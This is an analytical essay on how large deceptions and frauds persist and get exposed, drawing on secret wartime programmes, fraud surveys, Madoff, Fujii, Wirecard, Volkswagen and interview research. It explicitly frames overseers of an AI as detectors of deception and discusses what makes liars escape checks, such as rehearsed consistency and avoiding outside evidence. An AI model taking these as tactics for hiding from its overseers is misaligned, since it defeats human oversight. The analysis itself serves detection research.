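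The six cases give little support to the idea that someone always talks. Only Biopreparat's secrecy clearly ended because a leading participant changed sides. The American government revealed the Manhattan Project itself once it had used the bomb, and the British government could have tried to stop Winterbotham's book. Outsiders exposed COINTELPRO by stealing documents. Buxtun had worked for the organisation behind the Tuskegee study but had no part in the study. All six programmes came to light, so the ways their secrecy ended may not be typical, but the cases show that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades.

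### What kept so many people quiet

The most obvious protection was to divide up the knowledge. The Manhattan Project's managers told workers only what their jobs required, and according to Atomic Archive, many learned what they had been working on from radio reports of Hiroshima. A comment on *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a Schneier on Security blog post about Grimes's paper, quotes a 1945 estimate from *Life* magazine that no more than a few dozen people had known the project's full meaning, and perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms. This is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but the number of people who know a secret matters a lot. At Grimes's lowest p, 130,000 people have only a 29 percent chance of keeping a secret for three years, while 1,000 people have a 99 percent chance.

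People work better when they understand what they are doing, so dividing up knowledge hampers their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, at first wanted the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in uniform and under military control. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that they needed to talk freely among themselves. Someone at Los Alamos could reveal much more than a factory worker who didn't know what the factory made. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both worked there, and historians consider them the most important Soviet atomic spies, according to the MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

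Loyalty mattered at least as much. Most people at Bletchley Park believed in what they were doing, and after the war they had little reason to talk. Jean Briggs Watters, who helped to decrypt Enigma messages there, died in 2018 without ever revealing details of her work, although others had begun publishing theirs more than 40 years earlier. Hagen notes that many of those involved at Tuskegee seem to have continued to think the study was justified, which would have given them little reason to expose it.

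Fear of punishment kept people quiet too. Staff at Bletchley Park had signed the Official Secrets Act, under which they could go to prison for talking. American prosecutors charged Drake after he went to a reporter, and Snowden fled the country. But the same threat can encourage an accomplice to talk if the first to confess escapes punishment. People in the secret programmes could not escape punishment this way at home, because the state that would have had to spare them was running the programme, so Pasechnik had to go to another country.

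Loyalty and fear affect many people at once, so their chances of leaking aren't independent of one another, although Grimes's formula assumes they are. Ten thousand people with the same patriotism and fear of prison may be little more likely to produce a leak than one thousand. When circumstances change, the risk can rise for all of them together. After Winterbotham's book appeared, many other veterans of Ultra told their stories.

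### Hidden from the public or from a rival

A secret can stay hidden from the public long after a rival has learned it. American newspapers didn't reveal the atomic bomb, and Germany and Japan didn't penetrate the project. But the Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014) describes how Soviet spies held trusted positions inside it. The Soviet government had no reason to tell anyone. Outsiders can't tell whether a secret is still undiscovered or a rival is quietly using it.

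The Manhattan Project's security officers didn't know that its secrets had been stolen. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a page of the official history from 1944 that credits prompt action with stopping any substantial information from getting out. Investigators were then handling many leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. They were finding careless people but missing skilled spies, and catching the careless people may have made them more confident that they were stopping the spies too.

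Rivals have more reason to look for a deception than the public does, because they lose something if they are wrong, and they have trained staff to do it. The overseers of an AI are more like a rival's intelligence service than like the public in this respect, provided they are checking. But motivated rivals have also missed large deceptions. German officials investigated several times whether the Allies were reading Enigma messages and concluded that the machine was secure. The British had deliberately given them other explanations, sometimes by sending a reconnaissance aircraft to be seen near a convoy before attacking it. Special units also controlled which commanders received Ultra and how they used it.

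Crypto AG's customers were governments with secrets to protect. During the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina came to suspect that its machines were compromised. The company sent an expert who blamed a different, outdated device, and Argentina kept buying. The deception worked on weaker or more trusting governments, but the most capable ones, the Soviet Union and China, never trusted the machines enough to use them.

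Western governments had strong evidence about Soviet biological weapons ten years before Pasechnik defected. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American intelligence doubted this because many of the victims seemed to have inhaled the bacteria. But some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible, and outsiders couldn't inspect the site, so the matter remained unsettled.

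## Who and what brings frauds to light

Six secret programmes are too few to show what usually ends a deception. Researchers have much larger collections of fraud cases, and some studies of fabricated research and everyday lies. These sources mostly record who raised the alarm or what finally proved the lie, and contain much less about what first made someone suspicious.

### How fraud examiners say cases begin

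The ACFE asked its examiners how each fraud first came to light. Tips were the most common answer, as they have been in every edition of the survey since 1996.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
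| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | not given |

Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent. Tips from employees therefore led to the discovery of just under a quarter of all the frauds. External auditors found fewer frauds than people came across by accident, partly because they look for errors big enough to distort a company's accounts, and most of these frauds were too small to do that.

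The ACFE concludes that active methods such as surveillance can find fraud up to four times faster than passive ones such as hearing from the police. But frauds that the police bring to an organisation's attention have usually got past the organisation's own checks already, so they are bound to be old. Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel discovered frauds after a median of 11 months, against 17 for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because these organisations may also have been better run in other ways.

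The survey counts only tips that exposed a fraud. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor. If the supervisor ignored them, as happened to the warehouse clerk in the invented case, the survey may record the fraud as detected by whatever exposed it later.

In the ACFE's survey, 84 percent of the culprits had shown at least one behavioural warning sign that colleagues could notice, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. Many honest people do these things too, and the survey has no comparison group to show how many. Still, fraudsters have a good reason to avoid holidays, because whoever covers their job for two weeks may find that the ledgers don't agree.

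### Who moves first in large corporate frauds

Dyck and colleagues tried to identify who set off the events that exposed each of 216 frauds at large American companies. They coded the cases twice, then sent other researchers a 70-page document of the most revealing news articles and asked for corrections. They also checked share prices, which fell by an average of 20 percent in the two days around the date they had chosen for each case. This suggests that they had usually found the right event, though not necessarily the right person behind it.

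In 64 cases, or 30 percent, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. Most of these disclosures followed a change of management or a financial crisis that forced the company to restructure. The percentages usually quoted from the study cover only the other 152 cases, including those exposed by employees acting on their own.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
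|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
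| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, together exposed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. Industry regulators, which mainly oversee matters such as aviation or drug safety, exposed twice as many as the SEC.

Some of these numbers, such as the count for short sellers, depend heavily on the coding rules. News reports identified a short seller as the source in only five cases. Dyck and colleagues added 17 more in which bets against the company's shares had risen unusually far in the three months before the fraud came out. They reasoned that short sellers profit from spreading bad news but have no reason to identify themselves. Ten of those 17 cases would otherwise have counted as disclosures by the company.

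Dyck and colleagues credit a newspaper with exposing a fraud only if its article doesn't attribute the information to any source, named or unnamed. Jonathan Weil's *Wall Street Journal* article met this test, so they count Enron under the media. Weil had pointed out that much of the profit reported by energy traders came from their own estimates of what long-term contracts would be worth, not from cash they had received. This gap between profits and cash was the first thing that looked wrong. *Fortune* magazine later published its own sceptical article, and Enron's chairman complained to the editor that it relied on a source who would profit if the share price fell. Someone who thought the *Fortune* article was decisive could therefore credit a short seller. Crediting Sherron Watkins, the popular choice, would make Enron an employee case.

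The results also depend on which cases are studied. Dyck and colleagues cite another researcher's sample of companies that the SEC had sanctioned, most of them much smaller than the companies in their own sample. In 71 percent of those cases, the company itself brought the fraud to light.

### Rewards and reprisals

Few large frauds can happen without several employees knowing, and many of those employees aren't accomplices. Yet employees exposed only 26 of the 216 cases. Dyck and colleagues found an obvious reason in what happened to those who spoke up. More than a third hid their identity. Of those whose names came out, 82 percent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

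Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to make money from what he knew. He approached a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and earned only a small consulting contract.

The exception is fraud against the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports it can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Whistleblowers in three such cases in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though they waited years for the money. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

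Dyck and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, but the healthcare effect was about as large after accounting for this. The rewards also did not seem to encourage baseless claims, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere.

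These are shares of the frauds that came out, so they don't prove that rewards brought more frauds to light. Employees may have reported frauds that an auditor or journalist would have exposed later. But healthcare frauds seem unlikely to give employees three times as much cause for suspicion as other frauds do. More likely, employees in other industries notice just as much but keep quiet.

Auditors also had reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 15 percent when someone else exposed it. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, and put independent directors in charge of hiring and firing auditors. A new professional standard also gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. Among frauds exposed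 by outsiders or employees, the share that auditors exposed rose from 6 percent to 24 percent.

Dyck and colleagues can't tell which change caused the rise, since the destruction of Arthur Andersen had also shown auditors what they stood to lose. The rise is still informative because auditors already examined companies' books before 2002. If those books contained contradictions, auditors had either missed or ignored them. The same law protected whistleblowers from being fired, but the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent. Keeping their jobs gives employees little incentive to report fraud if colleagues shun them and promotions stop, and none if the fraud bankrupts the company.

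### Fabricated research

In *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012) examined known cases of scientific fraud and found that most of them came out because someone with inside information reported them. Peer review and replication exposed far fewer, although a made-up result should sooner or later conflict with a real one when other laboratories repeat the experiment. The study used a convenience sample, meaning the cases the researchers could readily find, so it can't be used to estimate how many fabricated results remain unnoticed.

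Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented data for years and became a dean at Tilburg University. His papers passed peer review at leading journals, and when people raised doubts about him, nothing came of it. In 2011, three young researchers in his department reported him to the department head, and investigators eventually found fraud in 55 of his publications.

The three researchers who reported Stapel became suspicious of his data because it looked too good to be true, and they spent months gathering evidence before they went to the head of department. A table of detection methods would list this case under whistleblowers, although the researchers hadn't seen Stapel invent anything and he hadn't confided in them.

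Replication understandably did less to expose frauds. When a second laboratory fails to get the same result, something is wrong, but it isn't necessarily fraud. The first laboratory may have been unlucky, or the second may have changed something that mattered. A colleague who works nearby, however, can ask which school filled in the questionnaires and where the forms are now.

### How people catch everyday lies

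In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Park, Levine and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. Only about 2 percent had relied solely on how the liar spoke or behaved. Most had heard the truth from someone else, found physical evidence, noticed a conflict with something they already knew, or received a confession, often long after the lie. This fits the laboratory results reported in Sánchez and Masip's *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (2020), where people who had only a stranger's words and manner to go on judged correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

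In *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, Novotny, Carr and Frank (2018) objected that Park and colleagues had asked only about the last step in discovering a lie. Someone may become suspicious for one reason and then find proof of a different kind. Novotny and colleagues asked some students about a lie they had discovered and others about a lie they had suspected.

| What the students mentioned | Discovered lies (75 students) | Suspected lies (83 students) |
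|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 37% | 19% |
| Information from someone else | 36% | 7% |
| Conflict with what they already knew | 7% | 18% |
| A confession | 15% | 1% |
| The liar's speech or behaviour | 1% | 43% |
| A combination | 4% | 11% |

The first column closely matches the original study, but the second is very different. Information from other people, the closest equivalent to a tip, falls from 36 to 7 percent, while conflicts with what the student already knew rise from 7 to 18 percent. In a second experiment with 142 students, behaviour made up 14 percent of the reasons given for discovered lies and 38 percent for suspected ones, a smaller gap in the same direction.

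The 43 percent needs some care, because a suspected lie may not have been a lie. If people can barely tell liars from honest strangers by their manner, many suspicions based on manner will be wrong. Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, re-examined the data and concluded that behaviour matters more for suspecting lies than for discovering them, but isn't the main trigger for either.

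At least one later study differs from the work of Park and colleagues on how people discover lies. Sánchez and Masip asked 70 Spanish students how they had detected lies. Those who described one particular lie mentioned an average of three behavioural clues and fewer than two of any other kind. An earlier study by Masip and a colleague had found the reverse. Its participants were mostly middle-aged men and included police officers, which may explain the difference. Sánchez and Masip also counted every clue a student mentioned, whether or not it was decisive, and this may have affected their result.

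Contradictions are much more common in these studies than the category labels suggest. If a man says he was ill on Saturday and a friend mentions seeing him at a party, the researchers would classify this as information from someone else, but it exposes the lie by contradicting it. Physical evidence usually contradicts the lie too. Information from others, physical evidence and conflicts with prior knowledge together account for 80 percent of the discovered lies in the table.

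### Whether tips start with contradictions

The ACFE survey leaves open whether people or contradictions expose more frauds. Tips account for 43 percent of discoveries, far more than any other method, but the methods that involve checking records or transactions (internal and external audits, management review, document examination, account reconciliation and automated monitoring) also add up to 43 percent. Assuming all of these checks turned up a mismatch, contradictions started somewhere between about 43 percent of the discoveries, if none of the tipsters had noticed one, and 86 percent, if all of them had.

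Some tipsters didn't need to notice a contradiction. If a purchasing manager asks a supplier for a bribe, the supplier knows about the corruption directly, and corruption featured in 45 percent of the cases. Accomplices also know directly. Weston Smith, a vice president at the hospital company HealthSouth, exposed a fraud he had taken part in, and a court sentenced him to 27 months in prison. Dyck and colleagues count him as an employee whistleblower. They put Cendant, one of the costliest frauds in their sample, in the same category, but the whistleblowers there were accounting staff integrating a newly acquired company. Those staff are much more likely to have started from figures that didn't fit.

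Analysts and short sellers mostly work from published reports and industry trends, and auditors compare a company's accounts with its records. These three groups exposed 59 of the 152 frauds in the study, or 39 percent, which is roughly the share that came to light because someone noticed a mismatch. The true share could be lower, since some of them may have had a secret tip from an insider, or higher, since some of the journalists, regulators and employees must also have started from a mismatch.

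So contradictions probably start many more discoveries than the headline figures indicate. This supports the view that large lies collapse under their own contradictions less than it may seem to, because someone still has to report the contradiction and someone else has to act on the report.

Suppose ten employees notice that something is wrong in a given year. Each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, and managers follow up half of all reports. The fraud then has about a 14 percent chance of exposure that year. If false records pile up until 20 employees notice, the chance rises to 26 percent. But if people also get used to the odd figures, and each becomes half as likely to report them, it stays at 14 percent. Contradictions could therefore accumulate for years without making exposure more likely, which might be one reason why the ACFE's figures show no rise in that risk as frauds age.

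If only ten employees noticed but each was twice as likely to speak up, the risk would also rise to 26 percent. Statistics on who reported a fraud can't distinguish between these possibilities. To do that, we need case histories that show what people noticed and when, such as those of the investment manager Bernard Madoff and the German payments company Wirecard, where outsiders pointed out contradictions years before the frauds collapsed.

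## When the contradictions were already visible

A large deception can last for years after someone finds a clear contradiction and shows it to people with the power to act. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. In May 2000 an outsider gave the SEC a calculation suggesting that Madoff could not be making the trades he described. The scheme continued for another eight and a half years, until Madoff confessed in December 2008.

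### Too few options for Madoff's story

The outsider was Harry Markopolos, whose employer, a Boston investment firm, wanted to compete with Madoff and had asked him to copy the strategy. Madoff claimed to buy 30 to 35 large American shares that roughly tracked the S&P 100 index, and to trade two kinds of option on that index. Selling call options would bring in cash but give up any gains above a set level. Buying put options would cost money but limit losses if the market fell.

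Madoff's results looked too good. In his memo, which is among the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), Markopolos noted that Madoff had reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the market had fallen in 26. That record was improbable, but it didn't prove fraud. The options Madoff claimed to trade were easier to check, because newspapers printed how many existed.

On 2 May 2000 the index closed at 776.75, and each option contract covered 100 times that, or $77,675. There were 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts outstanding. A fund that invested with Madoff had said the strategy used calls and puts that each matched the value of the shares. Dividing the money in the strategy by $77,675 gives the number of contracts he needed of each kind. Markopolos thought in 2000 that Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion this way, and by March 2001 he had heard a figure of over $12 billion.

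| Money in the strategy | Contracts needed of each kind | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |
| $12 billion | 154,500 | 150% | 126% |

Madoff could not have run the strategy on the exchange with $12 billion. With $3 billion, enough options existed, but he would have held about a third of them. Markopolos argued that other traders would have noticed a position that large and moved prices against him. In emails that the SEC found in 2004, employees of another investment firm concluded that he could not have traded the options privately instead, because too few banks would have been willing to take the other side of the trades.

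The calculation took less than half an hour, as Markopolos (2009) told Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*. It showed that Madoff's explanation was probably false, but not what he was really doing. Markopolos thought Madoff might be running a Ponzi scheme or earning real profits illegally by front-running (trading ahead of his own customers' orders). He told the SEC that he had no hard evidence, only suspicions.

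### Asking Madoff about Madoff

The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, according to its inspector general (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One came from Markopolos, who submitted it several times and listed about 30 warning signs in the 2005 version. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent source.

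The SEC came close to exposing Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds American securities, but got them from Madoff instead. In the examination that began after a hedge fund manager complained in 2003, staff drafted a letter asking another market body for Madoff's trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2005 a bank that Madoff had named as clearing his trades told staff that his account there showed no recent transactions. In a later investigation, staff asked whether he held any options on a particular date and learned that he held none. Nobody followed up on either answer.

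In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his DTC account number and assumed that they would call on Monday morning and find him out. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* quotes him as thinking it was "the end, game over". The SEC did not check the trades, and the Royal Gazette's *Madoff was 'astonished' to escape detection by SEC* reports that the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

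Consultants later compared Madoff's holdings at the DTC with his client paperwork, which the SEC had not done. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports that on 26 January 2005 his firm held 90,200 shares in 14 large companies at the DTC. The paperwork he had given a single client fund listed 35,682,300 shares in the same companies for that date, almost 400 times as many. Markopolos could not have done a check like this, because only regulators and a few market bodies could see Madoff's actual trading records.

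Inexperience explains part of the failure. Kotz describes examiners who knew little about this kind of fraud and focused on front-running. When they caught Madoff in a contradiction, they often asked him to explain it and accepted implausible answers. Two SEC offices examined him at the same time without knowing it, until he told one of them about the other. Kotz found no evidence that a personal or financial connection to Madoff had influenced the staff.

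Many private investors noticed the same warning signs and kept their money away from Madoff, which protected them but did nothing to expose him. Others were reassured that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud, and Madoff mentioned the examinations to hesitant clients. A poor check can therefore make a deception safer than no check would. Madoff confessed only during the financial crisis, when clients wanted back more money than he had.

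### Data that were too tidy

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published papers that contained evidence against him. Many of his trials tested granisetron, a drug that prevents nausea and vomiting after surgery. In April 2000, Kranke, Apfel and colleagues described his results as "incredibly nice" in *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting by Fujii*. They had examined how many patients had headaches, a common side effect, in 21 of his trials, and the numbers were too similar to be likely by chance.

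Similar results can be suspicious because real numbers vary, and a forger who writes down a plausible number every time leaves out that variation. Suppose 10 percent of patients get a headache and each trial gives the drug to 50 people. The average trial will have five headaches, but only about 52 percent of trials will have four, five or six. The chance that 20 trials in a row fall in that range is 0.52 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 500,000.

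The journal printed a reply from Fujii and took the matter no further. *The Fujii story* (Tramèr, 2013) is a frank account of what happened next, written by a journal editor who was also on the panel that wrote guidelines on nausea after surgery. Most anaesthesia journals seem to have quietly stopped publishing Fujii's work. He moved to journals in other fields, such as gynaecology and eye surgery, whose editors probably hadn't heard of the controversy. The guideline panel left out all of his nearly 70 trials without giving a reason, and nobody, including Fujii, asked for one.

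This silence misled people who had not heard the rumours. The British anaesthetist John Carlisle and a colleague cited Fujii 69 times in a 2006 review of the evidence. As late as 2012, two other researchers defended including 14 of his trials, partly by pointing out that no journal had retracted them.

In 2011 Fujii submitted a paper to the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*, and its editors told the head of his department that parts of the data looked implausible. His university found that the study had no ethical approval and could not establish that it had taken place. In 2012 Carlisle published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials, and 23 journal editors asked the institutions where Fujii had worked to check all his work. The institutions vouched for only nine of 192 papers. Tramèr counts 183 retractions, which came 12 to 13 years after the first published warning.

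### How Carlisle's method works

Carlisle examined the data recorded about patients before treatment. In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets the drug, so the two groups should differ slightly in characteristics such as age and weight. The p-value for each difference is the probability that chance would produce one at least that large. If the trial was random, the p-values for measurements such as age should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth above 0.9. If someone has invented the data and made the groups look well matched, too many will be close to 1.

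Suppose each group has 50 patients and their ages have a standard deviation of 12 years. The difference between the groups' average ages will then have a standard deviation of 12 × √(2/50), or 2.4 years, so the averages will be within 0.3 years of each other in only about 10 percent of trials. One such trial wouldn't be suspicious, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in ten billion times.

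A second analysis found the same lack of variation in how well the drugs worked. Carlisle (2012), in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, used I², which estimates the share of variation between trials that chance doesn't explain. For granisetron's effect on nausea, I² was 66 percent across 16 trials by other researchers and zero across 28 by Fujii. It was also zero for most of Fujii's other results. His trials made granisetron look between 1.3 and 2.5 times as effective as others found it, which distorted the evidence doctors relied on.

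These methods can make errors look like fraud. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* warns that odd statistics show only that something is wrong with a publication, and that finding out why takes an investigation. Even an investigation may not settle everything. University of Tsukuba (2013) confirmed that Fujii had run some of his experiments there, but had too little data to tell whether he had run them as described.

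Statistical checks have since become more routine. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, the journal *Anaesthesia* decided in 2016 to use Carlisle's method to screen every randomised trial it received. A forger who knows this can generate more realistic numbers, so the method works best on data invented before the method was well known.

### Wirecard and the wrong suspects

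Many more people were watching Wirecard, a German payments company, than had watched Fujii. In April 2015 the *Financial Times* began a series of articles questioning its accounts. That November the newspaper asked why Wirecard was paying about €340 million for Indian businesses whose main assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier. It later reported that a fund in Mauritius had bought the most important of these businesses for $37 million and, six weeks later, sold it and another business to Wirecard in a $326 million deal.

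In Germany, a panel called FREP examined company accounts first, and the financial regulator, BaFin, could step in afterwards. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Union's markets authority, ESMA, traces how both bodies responded to warnings about Wirecard. In 2016 a research firm accused the company of fraud and money laundering, and BaFin investigated people who had bet against its shares. A whistleblower told FREP that large sums in the group's accounts seemed to be missing from those of its subsidiaries. FREP finished its examination that December and found no sign of incorrect accounting.

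In early 2019 the *Financial Times* reported evidence of forged contracts in Singapore. BaFin asked FREP to examine the accounts, but it also imposed a two-month ban on betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against several people, including two journalists, for suspected market manipulation. In October the newspaper published internal documents listing 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through a partner company in Dubai. Fifteen of them told reporters they had never heard of the partner, and eight others had already closed down when Wirecard recorded the business.

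Under pressure, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and FREP decided to wait for the results. KPMG asked for bank statements showing €1 billion that trustees supposedly held for Wirecard, and the company couldn't produce them. In June 2020 the banks supposedly holding €1.9 billion for Wirecard told its regular auditor, EY, that the documents confirming the money were forgeries. Wirecard filed for insolvency nine days later, just over five years after the first articles.

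The two German bodies failed even though ESMA judged their staff well qualified and their resources adequate. ESMA said it had tried to avoid judging them with hindsight. FREP had not been sceptical enough, and the two bodies disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud. Both may also have lacked the legal power to demand the information they needed to support a suspicion. The banks' answer exposed the fraud when five years of press reports had not, because Wirecard couldn't dismiss it as an attack by people who wanted its share price to fall.

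### Cases that took months

North Korea's deception was exposed much faster. In May 1992 the country told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and took samples of plutonium and nuclear waste.

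Plutonium contains a natural clock. One form of it, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium chemically removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If λ is 0.693/14.3, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after t years is roughly:

e^(λt) − 1

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated all the plutonium at once, every sample should have given the same date. Instead, the dates indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991. The composition of the waste didn't match that of the declared plutonium either.

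The North Koreans seem not to have realised how much the inspectors could learn from traces of dust. The IAEA also had a strong motive to look hard, because it had recently missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq. In February 1993 it demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The contradiction had exposed a false declaration, but the inspectors never established how much plutonium there was, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

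Volkswagen's deception lasted longer but was exposed fairly quickly once someone measured the cars' emissions on the road. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in America that ran their pollution controls fully only during laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The group that paid for the tests wasn't looking for cheating and had expected the American cars to be clean.

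Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 for a supposed repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Federal and state regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Its excuses had delayed the admission by about 16 months. The regulators could repeat the measurement after each excuse, and they could stop Volkswagen from selling cars.

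Statistics alone started two other successful investigations. *Just Post It* (2013) describes how the psychologist Uri Simonsohn came to suspect two other psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters. Sanna had reported groups with very different average scores but almost identical standard deviations. Simonsohn simulated the experiments many times and found that chance almost never produced such a close match. He also found the same pattern in other work by Sanna but not in similar studies by other people.

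Simonsohn then asked for the original data. In one of Smeesters's studies, people had supposedly said how much they would pay for a T-shirt. People usually answer such questions with round numbers like $10 or $15, but Smeesters's participants did not favor them. Smeesters denied inventing data, but both men resigned in 2012, about a year after Simonsohn began asking questions.

The evidence was much like the evidence against Fujii, whose case took 12 years. One difference is that Simonsohn contacted the researchers privately, obtained data for a further check, and ruled out innocent explanations before accusing anyone. Universities were also more alert to fraud after Diederik Stapel's exposure in 2011, which probably helped.

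### Liars who keep their story straight

Madoff contradicted both himself and the records. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, he told examiners he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also told them he had stopped using options in January 2004, but some trade confirmations he sent to a client in 2005 listed them. Research on interviews gives much less support than one might expect to the common belief that a changing story is a clear sign of lying.

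The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall began studying repeated interviews in the late 1990s. They found that observers often judged suspects by the consistency of their accounts, but that this did little to help them identify the liars. People telling the truth reconstruct an event from memory each time, forgetting some details and recalling new ones, while liars try to remember and repeat their earlier answers. As a result, liars can seem as consistent as people telling the truth, or even more so.

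*The Inconsistent Suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2014) reviews the evidence on four kinds of consistency: within one statement, between one person's statements, between the statements of several suspects, and between a statement and other evidence. Liars were generally no less consistent than truth-tellers within a statement or from one interview to the next, and suspects who had prepared together could agree with each other very well. Comparing statements with outside evidence was much more useful for detecting lies.

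Unexpected questions can make prepared liars contradict one another. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who had eaten lunch together or only claimed to have. The liars had prepared for questions about the meal, but not for a request to sketch the restaurant. The researchers correctly classified about 80 percent of the pairs by comparing each pair's sketches. Nero's enemies Scaevinus and Natalis made a similar mistake by failing to agree on what they had talked about.

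These findings weaken the earlier argument about the employee who invented a trip to Leeds. Of the 231 possible checks on her story after twenty questions, 210 compared her statements with each other and only 21 compared them with outside evidence. If she prepares well enough that her statements never contradict each other, her chance of going undetected rises from 10 percent to 81 percent. Her risk therefore depends much less on the total number of possible contradictions than on how many involve outside evidence, which she can't rehearse.

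### Why interviewers hold evidence back

A suspect who knows the evidence can invent a story to fit it. Interviewers can prevent this with a method called the strategic use of evidence. They ask for a full account first, then ask questions that cover innocent explanations for the evidence, and reveal the evidence only at the end.

Suppose someone stole a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If they mention the fingerprints at the start, a guilty suspect can say that he moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. If they first ask what he did in the shop and whether he touched any bags, he may deny having been near the briefcase. An innocent person who moved it has less reason to hide having done so.

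Hartwig and colleagues tested this with police trainees in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). Trainees who had learned the method were right about whether a suspect was lying in 85 percent of cases. Those who had the same evidence but no training in how to use it were right in 56 percent. The suspects were students who had taken part in a staged theft, so they had little to lose and no experience of being questioned by the police.

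Hartwig, Granhag and Luke (2014) combined the available experiments in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Investigative Interviews*. When interviewers used the method, liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did, by over one standard deviation. If scores were normally distributed, the average liar contradicted the evidence more than at least 84 percent of truth-tellers. For most signs of lying in speech and behaviour, *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) found a typical difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough for the average liar to stand out from only 54 percent of truth-tellers.

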